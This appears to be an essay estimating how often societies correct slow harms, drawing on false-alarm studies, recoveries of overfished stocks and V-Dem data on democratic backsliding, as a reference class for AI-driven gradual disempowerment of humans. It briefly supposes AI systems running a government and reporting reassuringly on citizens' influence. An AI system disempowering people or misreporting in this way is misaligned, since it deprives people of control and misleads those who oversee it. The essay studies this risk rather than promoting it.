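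Cox's criticism wouldn't necessarily add many false positives. Weak evidence of harm isn't strong evidence of safety, so these cases should usually move to the unsettled group, which is already the largest. If all 32 unsettled risks turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, there would be 36 false positives, or 41 percent of the list. If half of the 28 "real" risks also turned out to be harmless, there would be 50, or 57 percent. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but remain confident that genuine false positives are rare.

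Four in 88 is the share of complaints about overreaction that Hansen and colleagues could confirm. Global warming and the ozone layer are on the list because somebody once called them false alarms. Even if every verdict were right, the figure would not be the false-alarm rate of warnings in general. Another hundred weak complaints from critics would have lowered it to about 2 percent without any change in how regulators behaved.

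The list also doesn't show how many needless regulations escaped complaint. Suppose that regulators acted on 1,000 suspected risks. If critics noticed every false alarm, the four confirmed cases would mean a rate of 0.4 percent. If they noticed only one in twenty, there would have been about 80 false alarms, or 8 percent. The definition of a false positive also excludes warnings that regulators rightly ignored. For example, the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents, but no government restricted the vaccine because of it.

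Hansen and Tickner nonetheless write that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". This compares the results of two different searches. The number of false negatives in the agency's volumes depends on how many chapters the editors commissioned, and the number of false positives depends on a strict test applied to other people's complaints. They may still be right that false negatives are more common. They point out that an agency that acknowledges a hazard will face demands to act, that the remedy often conflicts with economic interests, and that the companies affected may accuse the agency of creating hysteria. This fits the history of leaded petrol quite well and is a reason to expect more false negatives, but nobody has counted both kinds of error in the same sample.

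### Thirty-one warnings, judged decades later

Mazur (2004), in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, avoided some of these problems by using a list that someone else had made earlier for another purpose. The list came from Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977), a book of more than 40 case studies of public alarm over technology, which Lawless intended as a representative sample of the concerns then in the news. Mazur dropped the cases that posed no serious threat to human health, such as the corn blight, and a few others that were unsuitable. This left 31 warnings, most from between 1948 and 1971, on subjects as varied as DDT, birth control pills, nuclear waste and injuries on synthetic turf.

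Mazur then asked whether each warning had proved true, as distinct from whether it had been wise at the time. He generally accepted the current position of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences. Unlike Hansen and colleagues, he tried hard not to leave cases unsettled, because a long enough search will turn up an expert to defend almost any warning. When the evidence was inconclusive, he went by what regulators believed. For example, nobody knows whether very low doses of X-rays do any harm, but nearly all regulators agree that people should avoid unnecessary exposure, so he counted that warning as valid.

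According to a review in the magazine Resources, also titled *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur found 18 valid warnings and 13 invalid ones. That is 58 percent valid, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 41 to 74 percent if we treat the 31 warnings as a random sample. A publicised warning from this period was therefore about as likely to be true as false, or somewhat more likely.

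Mazur's false-alarm rate of 42 percent is about nine times the figure from Hansen and colleagues' list. Much of the gap comes from how they drew their samples, but some comes from how they judged the cases. In 1959, for instance, Americans were alarmed to hear that cranberries contained traces of a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. Resources describes this as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner consider it unsettled. They cite Mazur for seven of their 88 cases, presumably because he had judged those warnings mistaken, but they accepted none of the seven as a false positive.

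Mazur mainly wanted to find early signs that a warning would turn out to be true. The clearest sign was the warning's source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared in isolation than if the news was already full of similar fears. The amount of news coverage made no difference, and neither did hype, meaning unusual efforts by sources or journalists to get attention.

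*Silent Spring*, the book that alerted the public to the dangers of DDT, is an exception to both of the signs that worked. Rachel Carson wrote it as a journalist and citizen rather than as a working scientist, and her readers still remembered the scares over cranberries and thalidomide. The finding about sources may also be partly circular, because Mazur relied on established scientific bodies to decide which warnings were true, and those bodies may be readier to accept warnings from established scientific institutions.

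The biggest limitation comes from Lawless. His team began with more than 200 episodes in which news about technology had alarmed part of the public, and chose 45 for detailed study without strict criteria. Any preference for dramatic or well-documented episodes would have carried over to Mazur's sample. The team also excluded workplace hazards, a serious gap because slow harms often reach workers first. The additive in leaded petrol killed factory workers before anybody had measured its effect on the public.

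Every case on the list had also become a public controversy. A reviewer in the magazine Choice pointed out that there is no comparable study of warnings that nobody heeded or hyped and that later proved true. This selection could make 58 percent too high or too low as a share of all warnings, since both sound and silly warnings can fail to reach the newspapers. A rate of correction based on these cases would probably be too high. Publicity puts pressure on governments, so harms that made the news were probably corrected more often than harms that only a few specialists knew about, and the list leaves out harms that nobody recognised.

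### Following up the valid warnings

None of these three collections gives a rate of correction, but Mazur's 18 valid warnings could be used to estimate one. Lawless included them whether or not governments had acted, and he finished his list before most of the long-run outcomes were known. The 28 real risks on Hansen and colleagues' list would be a worse starting point. People mostly complain about overreaction after regulators have acted, so a sample of those complaints would make governments look more responsive than they are.

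The researcher would first need to remove harms that weren't slow. Lawless's cases include botulism and a release of poison gas at a military site in Utah, and the response to a sudden accident is poor evidence about gradual disempowerment. Mazur counted the x-ray warning as valid partly because regulators had accepted it, so including it would slightly inflate the correction rate. It would be best to report the rate with and without it.

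Each remaining case needs a measure of the harm itself, such as the amount of a chemical in people's blood or the number of people exposed. The choice of measure can greatly change the recorded delay. American consumption of asbestos peaked in 1973 and then fell by more than 99 percent, largely because of lawsuits and partial restrictions, but the government didn't ban the last type still in use until 2024. The delay is half a century if correction requires a ban, but much shorter if it requires only a 90 percent fall in use. Measured by deaths, the correction comes later still, because asbestos diseases take decades to develop.

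A reasonable rule might require exposure to fall at least 80 percent below its peak and stay there for ten years. Those figures are somewhat arbitrary, so it would help to also give the results under a stricter and a looser rule.

The correction rate also depends on which countries are included. Lawless drew on American news, so the simplest question is whether the United States corrected each harm. The United States banned nearly all uses of DDT in 1972, while some other countries still spray it indoors against malaria. Estimating a worldwide rate would require checking each harm in every country, including harms that companies moved abroad after American regulators acted.

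It is harder to code why a harm ended. Needleman and Gee describe how lead paint was poisoning children who chewed on cribs and verandas. Much of Europe and Australia banned the paint between 1909 and the 1930s, which helped the children, but the bans were meant to protect painters. Researchers could defend either a lenient rule that counts this as a correction of the harm to children or a strict one that doesn't. The AI case seems to call for the strict rule, since we can't rely on a law passed for some other reason to restore people's influence. Harms that ended because a product went out of fashion should go in a separate group, as should those that regulators prevented before many people were exposed.

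The first public warning would be a suitable starting date for a comparison with AI, because people have already warned publicly about gradual disempowerment. Lawless's case histories record the events that raised each alarm, so this date should usually be available. Using it also avoids most problems with censoring. The latest of Mazur's warnings date from 1971, so by 2026 every case has had at least 55 years to run, and the researcher could find the share corrected within 10, 25 and 50 years by counting. Only cases where data collection stopped would need methods for incomplete observation.

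The resulting rate would apply to harms that turned out to be real. For gradual disempowerment, it would estimate how likely correction is if the warnings are true. Anyone using it would have to judge separately whether they are.

It would also be imprecise. If 12 of the 18 harms met the test within 50 years, the rate would be 67 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 44 to 84 percent. If only 12 of the 18 were slow harms and 8 of those met the test, the rate would be the same but the interval would widen to between 39 and 86 percent. Lawless's original list of more than 200 episodes would be much more useful, if somebody could recover it. If 58 percent of 200 warnings were valid, there would be about 116 harms to follow up, and a rate of 67 percent would have an interval of roughly 58 to 75 percent. The full list would also avoid whatever preferences shaped the choice of 45 cases,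 although it would still contain only hazards that had reached the news.

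## Collapsed fish stocks and the problem of who keeps the records

Overfishing is one of the few slow harms that researchers can count properly. It usually builds up over decades, and scientists have estimated, year by year, how many fish remain in hundreds of populations, or stocks. A stock enters these records because people fish it and scientists assess it, and it stays there whether or not it recovers. Researchers should therefore be able to take every stock that fell below some level and count how many recovered.

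### How scientists decide that a stock has collapsed

Scientists can't count the fish in the sea, so they estimate their total weight, or biomass. They build a model from past catches, surveys, and what biologists know about how fast the species grows, breeds and dies. They then work out how much people can catch without depleting the stock, and a fisheries agency is supposed to set and enforce limits to match.

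The usual target is the biomass that allows the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch fishers could take year after year. In the classic model, this is half the biomass the stock would have if nobody fished it. Most definitions of a stock in trouble use a fraction of that target. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) calls a stock overfished if it is below 80 percent of the target, according to Down To Earth's *UNOC3* (2025). *Resilience and Recovery of Overexploited Marine Populations* (Neubauer, Jensen and colleagues, 2013) counted a stock as depleted below 50 percent of the target and as recovered once it was back at the target. Branch and colleagues (2011) put collapse at 20 percent of the target, or 10 percent of the unfished biomass.

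For a stock that would weigh 100,000 tonnes without fishing, the thresholds are:

| Biomass in tonnes | Share of target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 or more | 100% | Recovered (Neubauer and colleagues) |
| Below 40,000 | 80% | Overfished (FAO) |
| Below 25,000 | 50% | Depleted (Neubauer and colleagues) |
| Below 10,000 | 20% | Collapsed (Branch and colleagues) |

If this stock fell to 9,000 tonnes and then grew to 30,000, it would have more than tripled and would no longer be collapsed or even depleted, but FAO would still call it overfished. Conservationists may use a different scale. *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes* (Baum, Davis and colleagues, 2011) points out that a 50 percent decline can be enough to list a species as vulnerable to extinction, although fisheries managers often aim for a decline of about that size.

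### Slow recovery, then good news

The early evidence was discouraging. *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes* (Hutchings, 2000) found very little sign that fish recover quickly from long declines, with the possible exception of herring and its relatives. *Marine Fish Population Collapses* (Hutchings and Reynolds, 2004) covered more than 230 populations, whose breeding stock had typically fallen 83 percent from its known peak. Most showed little or no change up to 15 years after a collapse.

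Less fishing didn't always help, either. *Influence of population decline, fishing, and spawner variability*, a follow-up to the 2000 paper, found that many populations that had declined by more than 60 percent barely recovered in the next 15 years, despite considerable cuts in fishing. This differs from the case of leaded petrol, where the conference and inquiry in the 1920s led to no lasting cut in sales.

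Neubauer and colleagues, who included Hutchings, were more hopeful. They modelled how long 153 stocks took to recover from 184 falls below half their target, using methods that allow for censoring. They concluded that most stocks have a good chance of recovering within ten years if fishing drops quickly and substantially. For a stock at 40 percent of its target, the median predicted time was five years with no fishing and eight years with fishing at the maximum sustainable rate. The uncertainty was large, and in the second case the middle half of the predictions ran from 5 to 27 years. Collapsed stocks took longer to recover, and their recovery times were harder to predict. Atlantic halibut off New England had stayed at around 1 percent of its target for about a century before rebuilding began.

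These predictions assume that people cut fishing. For the reference class, we need to know how often they do so and the stock recovers, and the paper's figures on that are much less encouraging. Sixty-two of the 153 stocks were still depleted, so at most 91, or 59 percent, could have been at their target, and some of those had probably recovered only partly. Only 23 percent of the 62 depleted stocks were being fished below the maximum sustainable rate. Neubauer and colleagues also cite an estimate that by 2010 only about 1 percent of the stocks worldwide that needed rebuilding had been rebuilt.

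*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) reported that scientifically assessed stocks were, on average, growing and at their target levels. Its database covered 882 stocks and about half of the world's reported marine catch. The 2009 version had only 166 stocks, mostly from rich countries, and *Rebuilding Global Fisheries* (Worm et al., 2009) found that 63 percent of assessed stocks still needed rebuilding. *Fish populations around the world are improving* (Sustainable Fisheries UW, 2020), an article from Hilborn's group at the University of Washington, reported that 78 percent of the stocks classed as overfished in 2009 had since improved.

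### Why the picture changed

Part of the change is real. Hutchings could follow a population for 15 years only if it had collapsed by the mid-1980s, and many of the important reforms came later. The United States tightened its fisheries law in 1996, Japan introduced catch limits based on assessments in 1997, and the EU reformed its policy in 2002. Among the stocks in Hilborn's database, fishing pressure fell from the mid-1990s and average biomass was rising by 2005, which is roughly the order we'd expect if the reforms worked. Hilborn's team also compared stocks with management records from about 30 countries and, the University of Washington reported, found healthier stocks where management was more intensive. This is only a correlation, but together with the timing it is decent evidence that the reforms worked.

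The researchers also measured different things. Hutchings asked whether populations had returned to their former abundance, which is much harder than reaching a target set at half the unfished level. Hilborn and colleagues averaged over all assessed stocks, including many that had never collapsed, so their result isn't a recovery rate. The 78 percent figure is closer to a recovery rate, but "improved" could mean a rise from 10 percent of the target to 15. Fish populations also fluctuate, so some stocks picked at a low point will look better a decade later regardless of what anyone does.

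Fish stocks can be on target on average even when many of them are below it. For example, one stock at 40 percent of its target and another at 160 percent average 100 percent. *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* (Britten, Duarte and Worm, 2021) summarises the data on assessed stocks in ten ways, combining five methods of averaging with two definitions of the target. Six of the ten showed recovery. Up to 48 percent of stocks were below their biomass target in 2016, compared with a peak of 57 percent in 2007, and up to 46 percent were still declining.

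A well-managed stock that hovers around its target will be below it about half the time, so the 48 percent is less bad than it sounds. But a correction rate has to be based on counts of individual stocks, and Britten and colleagues show that by this measure stocks had improved by only nine percentage points in nine years.

FAO's figures cover far more stocks and have been getting worse for decades. In its 2026 report, 62.4 percent of stocks were at sustainable levels and 37.6 percent were overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The sustainable share had been 64.5 percent in FAO's 2025 review. In *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026), MSC, which certifies sustainable seafood, attributes the fall partly to new methods and newly included stocks, so the difference between the two reports is weak evidence of decline.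 The long-term trend is stronger evidence, as Britten and colleagues put the rise in the overfished share at about four percentage points per decade since the 1970s.

FAO's percentages describe the state of stocks in a given year, so they don't directly contradict the claim that many stocks recover. Suppose 376 of 1,000 stocks are overfished, and over ten years 100 of these recover while another 100 become overfished. The overfished share is still 37.6 percent, although more than a quarter of the originally overfished stocks recovered. The share would also stay the same if no stocks recovered and no others became overfished. Estimating a correction rate requires following the same stocks over time, and the long records needed for that mostly come from places with strong fisheries agencies.

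### The stocks that nobody assesses

Stock assessments are expensive and need trained scientists, so rich countries do most of them. India, Indonesia and China alone take 30 to 40 percent of the world's catch from stocks that are essentially unassessed, according to the University of Washington. Agencies also tend to assess valuable stocks first.

Stock assessments are usually the first step in correcting the harm. An agency estimates the size of the stock, uses the estimate to set a catch limit, and enforces that limit. Stocks in countries without such an agency are less likely to recover and less likely to appear in the data. A recovery rate calculated from assessed stocks therefore mostly describes places where the correcting institutions work.

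Hilborn and colleagues' comparison suggests that the difference is large. Regions with less developed management had, on average, three times the harvest rate and half the stock abundance of intensively managed regions. They had no comparable numbers for regions without assessments and said only that stocks there were in poor shape. FAO's regional figures follow a similar pattern. World Fishing reports that 92.7 percent of stocks in the Northeast Pacific were sustainably fished in 2021, compared with 46 percent in the Southeast Pacific and 35.1 percent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

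Hilborn and colleagues take this as evidence that management works, and they may well be right. But if so, their good news doesn't carry over to the rest of the world. Suppose that 60 percent of assessed stocks recover after a collapse, and that half of all collapsed stocks are unassessed. If 20 percent of the unassessed stocks recover, the overall rate is 40 percent. If we know nothing about the unassessed half, the overall rate could be anywhere from 30 percent, if none of them recover, to 80 percent, if they all do.

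The growth of the database causes a similar problem. Researchers added stocks over ten years, but only stocks that somebody had already assessed. Countries often start assessing stocks as part of a wider effort to manage them, so a stock may enter the data just as its prospects improve. If so, a larger database would cover more of the world but still overstate how often stocks recover in places that never set up a fisheries agency.

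A researcher could avoid this by starting from catches, which countries record even when they don't assess the stock. A report for the conservation group Oceana did this for 1,320 stocks, using another research project's reconstruction of catches from 1950 to 2014. It classed only 18.5 percent as healthy and 8.2 percent as collapsed. The coverage is much better than Hilborn's, but the measurement is worse. Catches can fall because there are fewer fish, because a government has tightened its limits, or because diesel is expensive, and a model based mainly on catches may not reliably distinguish these causes.

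FAO tries to combine the strengths of both by using formal assessments where they exist, simpler models where there are only catch records and some supporting data, and expert judgment for the rest. For its 2025 *Review of the state of world marine fishery resources*, it consulted about 650 experts from 92 countries and covered 2,570 stocks. Saving Seafood (2025) puts the previous number at about 450 broader groupings. This is probably the least selective list available, though the quality of the evidence varies a lot between stocks.

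### Recoveries that later assessments erased

The records may be too optimistic even for the assessed stocks. Each new assessment estimates a stock's current biomass and re-estimates its biomass in earlier years, using more data than scientists had at the time. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) compares 756 estimates of then-current biomass, covering 230 stocks, with the latest estimates for the same years.

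The old estimates were too high for 66 percent of the stocks. On average they overstated a stock's share of its historical peak by 11.5 percent, so a stock that seemed to be at its target was about a tenth below it. Seventeen percent of the old estimates were more than 1.5 times the latest figure, and 8.5 percent were more than double. The errors were worst for stocks in bad shape, and estimates for collapsed stocks had typically halved after 14 years of hindsight.

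Overfished stocks also showed what Edgar and colleagues call phantom recoveries. The estimate for the most recent year tended to be the most inflated, and estimates for earlier years were closer to those in later assessments, so a flat stock could seem to be rising. In the next assessment, the rise had disappeared from those years and a new one had often appeared at the end of the series. Managers would then have two wrong reasons to limit fishing less, since the stock seemed both larger than it was and already recovering.

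Edgar and colleagues then corrected the latest assessments, assuming they were off by as much as earlier ones. This raised the number of collapsed stocks from 13 to 24, which is the "85% more" in the paper's summary but only 11 more stocks out of 230. The sample is, as they acknowledge, unusually well documented and managed, so the errors could easily be larger elsewhere.

The phantom recoveries may be partly a statistical artifact. Edgar and colleagues sorted stocks into overfished and sustainable by the latest estimate, which has errors of its own. Stocks whose latest estimate was too low would be more likely to be classed as overfished, and their older estimates would look too high by comparison. The reverse would happen in the sustainable group, where older estimates did turn out to be too low. They got similar results when they sorted the stocks by their status five years earlier, which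 helps, but errors in nearby years are probably correlated, so this may not fully remove the problem. The average overstatement of 11.5 percent across all 230 stocks doesn't depend on the sorting.

*Taking stock of global fisheries* (Froese and Pauly, 2024), a commentary in the same issue of Science, supported the findings and argued that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how well they are recovering. The commentary isn't a very independent check, since Edgar and colleagues relied partly on Froese's earlier work.

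Some of the causes may be technical, as there is often less data on depleted stocks. But Edgar and colleagues also suggest that modellers may adjust uncertain settings until the result matches what they expect, and that there is pressure to choose the most optimistic scenario because a pessimistic one means lower catches. Edgar writes in The Conversation (2024) that Australia's government set aside about A$24 million to buy back fishing permits, an expense it could probably have avoided by recognising the full extent of the depletion a decade earlier.

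### Keeping the record separate from the institution

Fisheries data tend to omit stocks that have no working agency, and whether the remaining stocks count as recovered often depends on the agency's own estimate. Both faults make correction look more common than it is. More generally, when researchers estimate how often institutions succeed, neither the choice of cases nor the measure of the outcome should depend on those institutions.

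For fish, the rule would mean drawing stocks from old catch records and keeping the unassessed ones in the sample. If nobody knows whether those stocks recovered, the researcher should report a range. A recovery should count only if it still shows up in an assessment perhaps ten years later, or in a survey that doesn't rely on data from fishing boats. Edgar and colleagues also recommend surveys in marine reserves, where nobody fishes, and a separate team to look for pessimistic scenarios.

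Complete independence is rarely possible. Governments collect most catch records too, and a government that can't manage its fisheries may also count its catches poorly. But a customs office or a fish market has less at stake in whether a stock has recovered than the agency that promised to rebuild it.

The same rule applies to evidence about AI-driven disempowerment. If a government handed many of its decisions to AI systems and then used those systems to report how much influence its citizens still had, a reassuring report would be weak evidence. Failures in fisheries are easier to correct in one respect, because an agency that lets a stock collapse still has its scientists, patrol boats and legal powers and can try again the following year, whereas a government that is dismantling its courts and elections removes the means of correcting its own behaviour.

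## Democratic backsliding, counted from its start

Democratic backsliding is the gradual loss of free elections, independent courts and a free press in a democracy, usually under an elected government. It directly damages the institutions that correct harms, and researchers have tracked it more fully than any other slow harm of this kind. Much of the record comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Over 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries on hundreds of features of democracy, and some of the ratings go back to 1789.

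V-Dem covers countries regardless of the state of their institutions, and their governments don't decide the scores, so its data don't have the two main faults of the fisheries records.

### How V-Dem identifies a decline

V-Dem combines some of its ratings into an Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. It covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, whether elected officials hold power, and freedom of expression and association. A method called Episodes of Regime Transformation searches the index for declines. As Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, a decline must meet two conditions:

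- It starts with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year.
- The total fall reaches at least 0.10.

The decline ends if the index rises by 0.03 or more in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or if five years pass without a change of at least 0.01. V-Dem then dates the end to the last year in which the index fell by 0.01 or more.

Nord and colleagues count a decline as reversed if a recovery of at least 0.10 begins within five years after the decline ends. They call the five-year limit arbitrary but reasonable, because most countries hold at least one national election in that time.

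Suppose a country scores 0.70 in 2001, followed by 0.68, 0.61 and 0.57. It has lost 0.13, so V-Dem records a decline from 2002 to 2004. The score stays at 0.57 until 2007, then rises to 0.62 in 2008 and 0.68 in 2009. The country has regained 0.11, and the recovery began four years after the decline ended, so V-Dem counts it as a reversal. If the same recovery had begun in 2010, V-Dem would have recorded a decline without a reversal, followed by a separate period of democratization.

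The limit determines whether some recoveries count as reversals. Argentina's army took power in 1966, and the country's score fell from 0.52 to 0.10. Recovery began in 1972, just within the limit, and the score reached 0.57 by 1974. The army took power again in 1976 and left in 1983. The two regimes lasted about equally long, but the second recovery began six years after the decline ended, so Nord and colleagues don't count it as a reversal.

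### How often countries reversed a decline

Nord and colleagues found 204 finished democratic declines between 1900 and 2022, and countries had reversed 98 of them. The version published in *Democratization* (2025) adds a year of data and reports somewhat higher rates. Slides by Nord (2025) give the total number of declines behind that version's main figure.

| Version and period | Declines | Reversed | Share |
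|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 working paper, 1900–2022 | 204 | 98 | 48% |
| Of these, before 1994 | 158 | 66 | 42% |
| Of these, since 1994 | 46 | 32 | 70% |
| 2025 article, 1900–2023 | 198 | 102 | 52% |
| 2025 article, last 30 years | – | – | 73% |

The total number of declines fell from 204 to 198 even though the article covers an extra year. V-Dem recalculates its whole data set every year, so old declines can appear or disappear. The difference between 48 and 52 percent is therefore too small to show that countries have become better at recovering.

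The rise from 42 percent before 1994 to 70 percent since is much larger, but censoring probably accounts for some of it. The working paper's rates leave out 40 declines that were still under way at the end of 2022. Counting them as failures lowers the overall rate from 48 to 40 percent. If all 40 began after 1993, the recent rate could be from 37 percent, if countries reverse none of them, to 84 percent, if they reverse them all.

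The 70 percent is probably too high, because recent reversals usually enter the table sooner than recent failures. A sharp rise in the index ends a decline immediately and counts as a confirmed reversal once it reaches 0.10. When a country settles into stable autocracy, V-Dem marks its decline as finished only after five years. The decline in Comoros, for instance, ended in 2020 but stayed on V-Dem's list of current declines until the 2026 edition.

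Nord and colleagues point out that about 28 of the 40 ongoing declines would be reversed if the recent trend continued. This estimate applies the 70 percent reversal rate to the declines that remain after many of those easier to reverse have ended. It would be safer to estimate the chance of reversal separately for declines that have lasted two, five and ten years.

Many of the reversed declines were also fairly quick. On average, they lasted 2.9 years and lowered the index score by 0.24. The score then stayed low for an average of 2.4 years and took another 3.7 to recover. The sample includes many military coups, which can suspend a parliament overnight but leave most of the state intact. Nord and colleagues suggest that such damage is easier to undo than a gradual takeover of courts and other institutions. Reversed declines since 1994 have lasted 3.9 years on average, which is closer to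 a slow harm but still short.

### Declines that began in democracies

The rates above include countries that were already autocracies and became more repressive. V-Dem's policy brief *U-turns* (2025) gives separate figures for the 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Roughly 80 percent led to a democratic breakdown, meaning the country became an autocracy. But 46 percent of the 99 declines were reversed after a breakdown.

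Whether this is a good record depends on what counts as correction. Only nine declines in over a century count if a society must stop the harm before it loses its democracy, but nearly half count if recovery after a few years of autocracy is enough. Applying the second standard to gradual disempowerment means assuming that people could still recover their influence after losing most of it.

The brief reports that over the last 30 years, countries restored democracy after 54 percent of breakdowns, or 42 percent of all declines in democracies. It doesn't give the number of recoveries, and the two percentages don't fit its totals of 41 breakdowns and 64 declines, because 54 percent of 41 is 22 and 42 percent of 64 is 27. Both would fit if V-Dem left out declines that were still running, since 15 recoveries would be 54 percent of 28 finished breakdowns and 42 percent of 36 finished declines.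 If this guess is right, those 15 recoveries are only 23 percent of all 64 declines, and another 28 are still running.

The same 64 declines show how much censoring can matter:

| Outcome by the end of 2023 | Declines since 1994 |
|---|---|
| Democracy broke down | 41 |
| Decline ended without a breakdown | 8 |
| Decline still running, democracy not yet broken down | 15 |

Among the 49 declines with a known outcome, eight democracies avoided a breakdown, or 16 percent. Including the 15 declines without a known outcome, the rate would be 12.5 percent (8 of 64) if all 15 eventually ended in breakdown and 36 percent (23 of 64) if none did. Both rates are consistent with everything V-Dem had recorded by then.

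The true survival rate is probably above 16 percent. V-Dem can record a breakdown while a decline is still running, but it can record survival only after the decline ends. Thirteen of the 41 breakdowns came from declines that were still running in 2023, while the 15 democracies that had survived so far count as unknown. Leaving out unfinished cases therefore makes survival look rarer than it is, although it makes reversal look more common.

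*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent count, up to the end of 2025. Of the 44 countries it lists as in decline, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 (54 percent) have broken down. That share is lower than the 84 percent of known outcomes in the brief, but it includes only declines that are still under way. V-Dem identified eight of the 13 surviving democracies as declining in the past two years, so those eight have had little time to break down.

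Eleven countries left the list in 2026, but not all of them had corrected their decline. V-Dem considers four of these exits good news, including those of South Korea and Mauritius. In another five countries, the decline had stalled at a lower level of democracy.

The 2026 report also lists ten reversals in progress. Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland turned around before their democracies broke down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia recovered democracy after losing it, although Zambia has since slipped back into a borderline autocracy. Benin and Thailand are still autocracies.

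### Early corrections that never enter the sample

V-Dem can recognise a decline only after the index has fallen by 0.10, and it then dates the decline from when the fall began. Cambodia, for example, first appeared on the list in 2026, with a decline dated from 2015. The yearly changes had been so small that they took about a decade to add up to 0.10.

If voters or judges stop a would-be autocrat after the index has fallen by 0.06, V-Dem treats the change as a fluctuation. This helps avoid false alarms, because small changes may only reflect disagreement between experts, but it also removes the earliest and perhaps most successful corrections from the sample.

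Suppose 100 democracies begin to slide. Forty stop before losing 0.10 on V-Dem's index, and ten of the other 60 stop later, before breaking down. V-Dem would record 60 declines, ten of which ended without a breakdown, so the survival rate would be 17 percent. Among all 100 democracies, it would be 50 percent.

V-Dem's brief reports that 54 percent of democracies, including Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland, have had no backsliding since 1994, and counts this as a form of resilience. Some of these countries may have stopped a threat early, but others may never have faced a serious one, so counting them all as successes could overstate how often backsliding is corrected.

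The 16 percent is therefore a poor guide to whether people will stop gradual disempowerment at its first signs. It's more relevant to what happens after they have lost substantial influence.

Dating a decline back to its start can also bias estimates of how long correction takes. If Cambodia had recovered in 2018, before its total loss reached 0.10, it would not be in the sample. Because the sample excludes such early recoveries, counting the years from 2015 as years without correction makes correction look slower than it is. A researcher using the Kaplan–Meier method should include each country only from the year its total loss reaches 0.10, even if its decline is dated from an earlier year.

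### Recoveries in autocracies and liberations from outside

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, argue that V-Dem's figures have encouraged too much optimism. They object to what V-Dem counts as a recovery and to how it mixes different causes, and they note that many recoveries are brief.

V-Dem's later publications use "U-turn" for every reversal, but the 2024 working paper used it only for the 68 that brought a country back to within 0.10 of its earlier score. Another 23 reversals ended at least 0.10 higher than they began, and seven ended at least 0.10 lower. Bianchi and colleagues found that 36 of the 68 began and ended as non-democracies, scoring below 0.5. Two more began as democracies and ended as non-democracies.

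Nord and colleagues say that their definition includes autocracies and that "democratic" refers only to an upward movement on the index. A less repressive autocracy can be an improvement for the people who live there, but an autocrat restoring a weak parliament is poor evidence that free courts and elections can reverse their own decline. Including autocracies is therefore a good reason not to apply the 48 or 52 percent figure to AI. This objection is weaker against the brief's 46 percent, which includes only declines that began in democracies.

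Bianchi and colleagues also object that V-Dem groups together very different events. The Netherlands counts as a reversal because its democracy returned after the German occupation. South Korea counts because it recovered from a president's gradual accumulation of power between 2008 and 2017. Only the South Korean case offers much evidence about whether a society can correct its own government.

The objection about wartime liberation is correct, but its effect on the overall rate is modest. By a rough count, 11 of the 98 reversals listed in the working paper involved the end of a foreign occupation: Belgium after each world war, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Czechoslovakia, Burma, the Philippines, and Kuwait after the Iraqi invasion. Counting these 11 as uncorrected lowers the rate from 48 to 43 percent, and removing them altogether gives 45 percent.

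Foreign intervention matters more for democracies before 1994. Only 22 reversals from that period began in democracies, and six of these were probably in the western European countries that Germany occupied in 1940. Other foreign interventions are harder to classify. American troops returned Haiti's president to office in 1994, for example, but Haitians had elected him.

Liberation distorts the recent figures less. According to V-Dem's brief, the vast majority of recent recoveries came from some combination of courts, elections, opposition parties, civil society and protest. Diplomatic pressure and support from abroad often helped, but only where a strong democratic movement already existed.

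If one country's citizens lost their influence to an AI-run state, other countries might be able to help them, but if people lost their influence everywhere, there would be no outside power to restore it. An estimate for a single country could therefore reasonably include some corrections by foreign armies, while an estimate for humanity as a whole should leave them out.

### How long recoveries last

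The most worrying result in Bianchi and colleagues is that recoveries ending in democracy have rarely lasted since 1994. They count a recovery as lasting if the index doesn't fall by more than 0.05 in the next five years. About 82 percent of those before 1994 lasted. Since then, nearly 90 percent have not, and the only two that have are Mali and Malawi.

The exact numbers are a little uncertain because the accepted manuscript refers to 21 recoveries after 1994 but gives the two that lasted as 10.5 percent, which would be correct for 19. Five of the 21 ended in 2022, the last year of the data, and Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet assess them. Leaving those out gives two lasting recoveries out of 16, or 12.5 percent.

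Recoveries that ended between 2018 and 2021 have a similar problem, because by 2022 they had been observed long enough to fail the test but not to pass it. V-Dem's list includes up to four of these, in Sri Lanka, Guinea-Bissau, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Without them, the rate is two out of 12, or 17 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 45 percent. Even the top of that range is far below the 82 percent for earlier recoveries.

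A stricter definition of correction therefore makes an enormous difference to the rate. Of the 46 finished declines since 1994 in the working paper:

| What counts as a correction | Number | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| A recovery of at least 0.10 | 32 | 70% |
| A recovery that ends in democracy | 21 | 46% |
| A democratic recovery known to have lasted five years | 2 | 4% |

If all nine recoveries with too little follow-up last, the bottom figure rises to 11 of 46, or 24 percent. The lower two shares somewhat understate how often democracies recover, because some of the 46 declines began in autocracies, which had no democracy to restore.

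The five-year test has faults. A fall of 0.05 is only half of what V-Dem requires before it recognises a new decline, so a country can fail the test without being in serious trouble. South Korea did not pass. Its score fell again after its recovery, but V-Dem still classed it as a liberal democracy at the end of 2025, after it had survived a president's attempt to impose martial law. The two countries that passed, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

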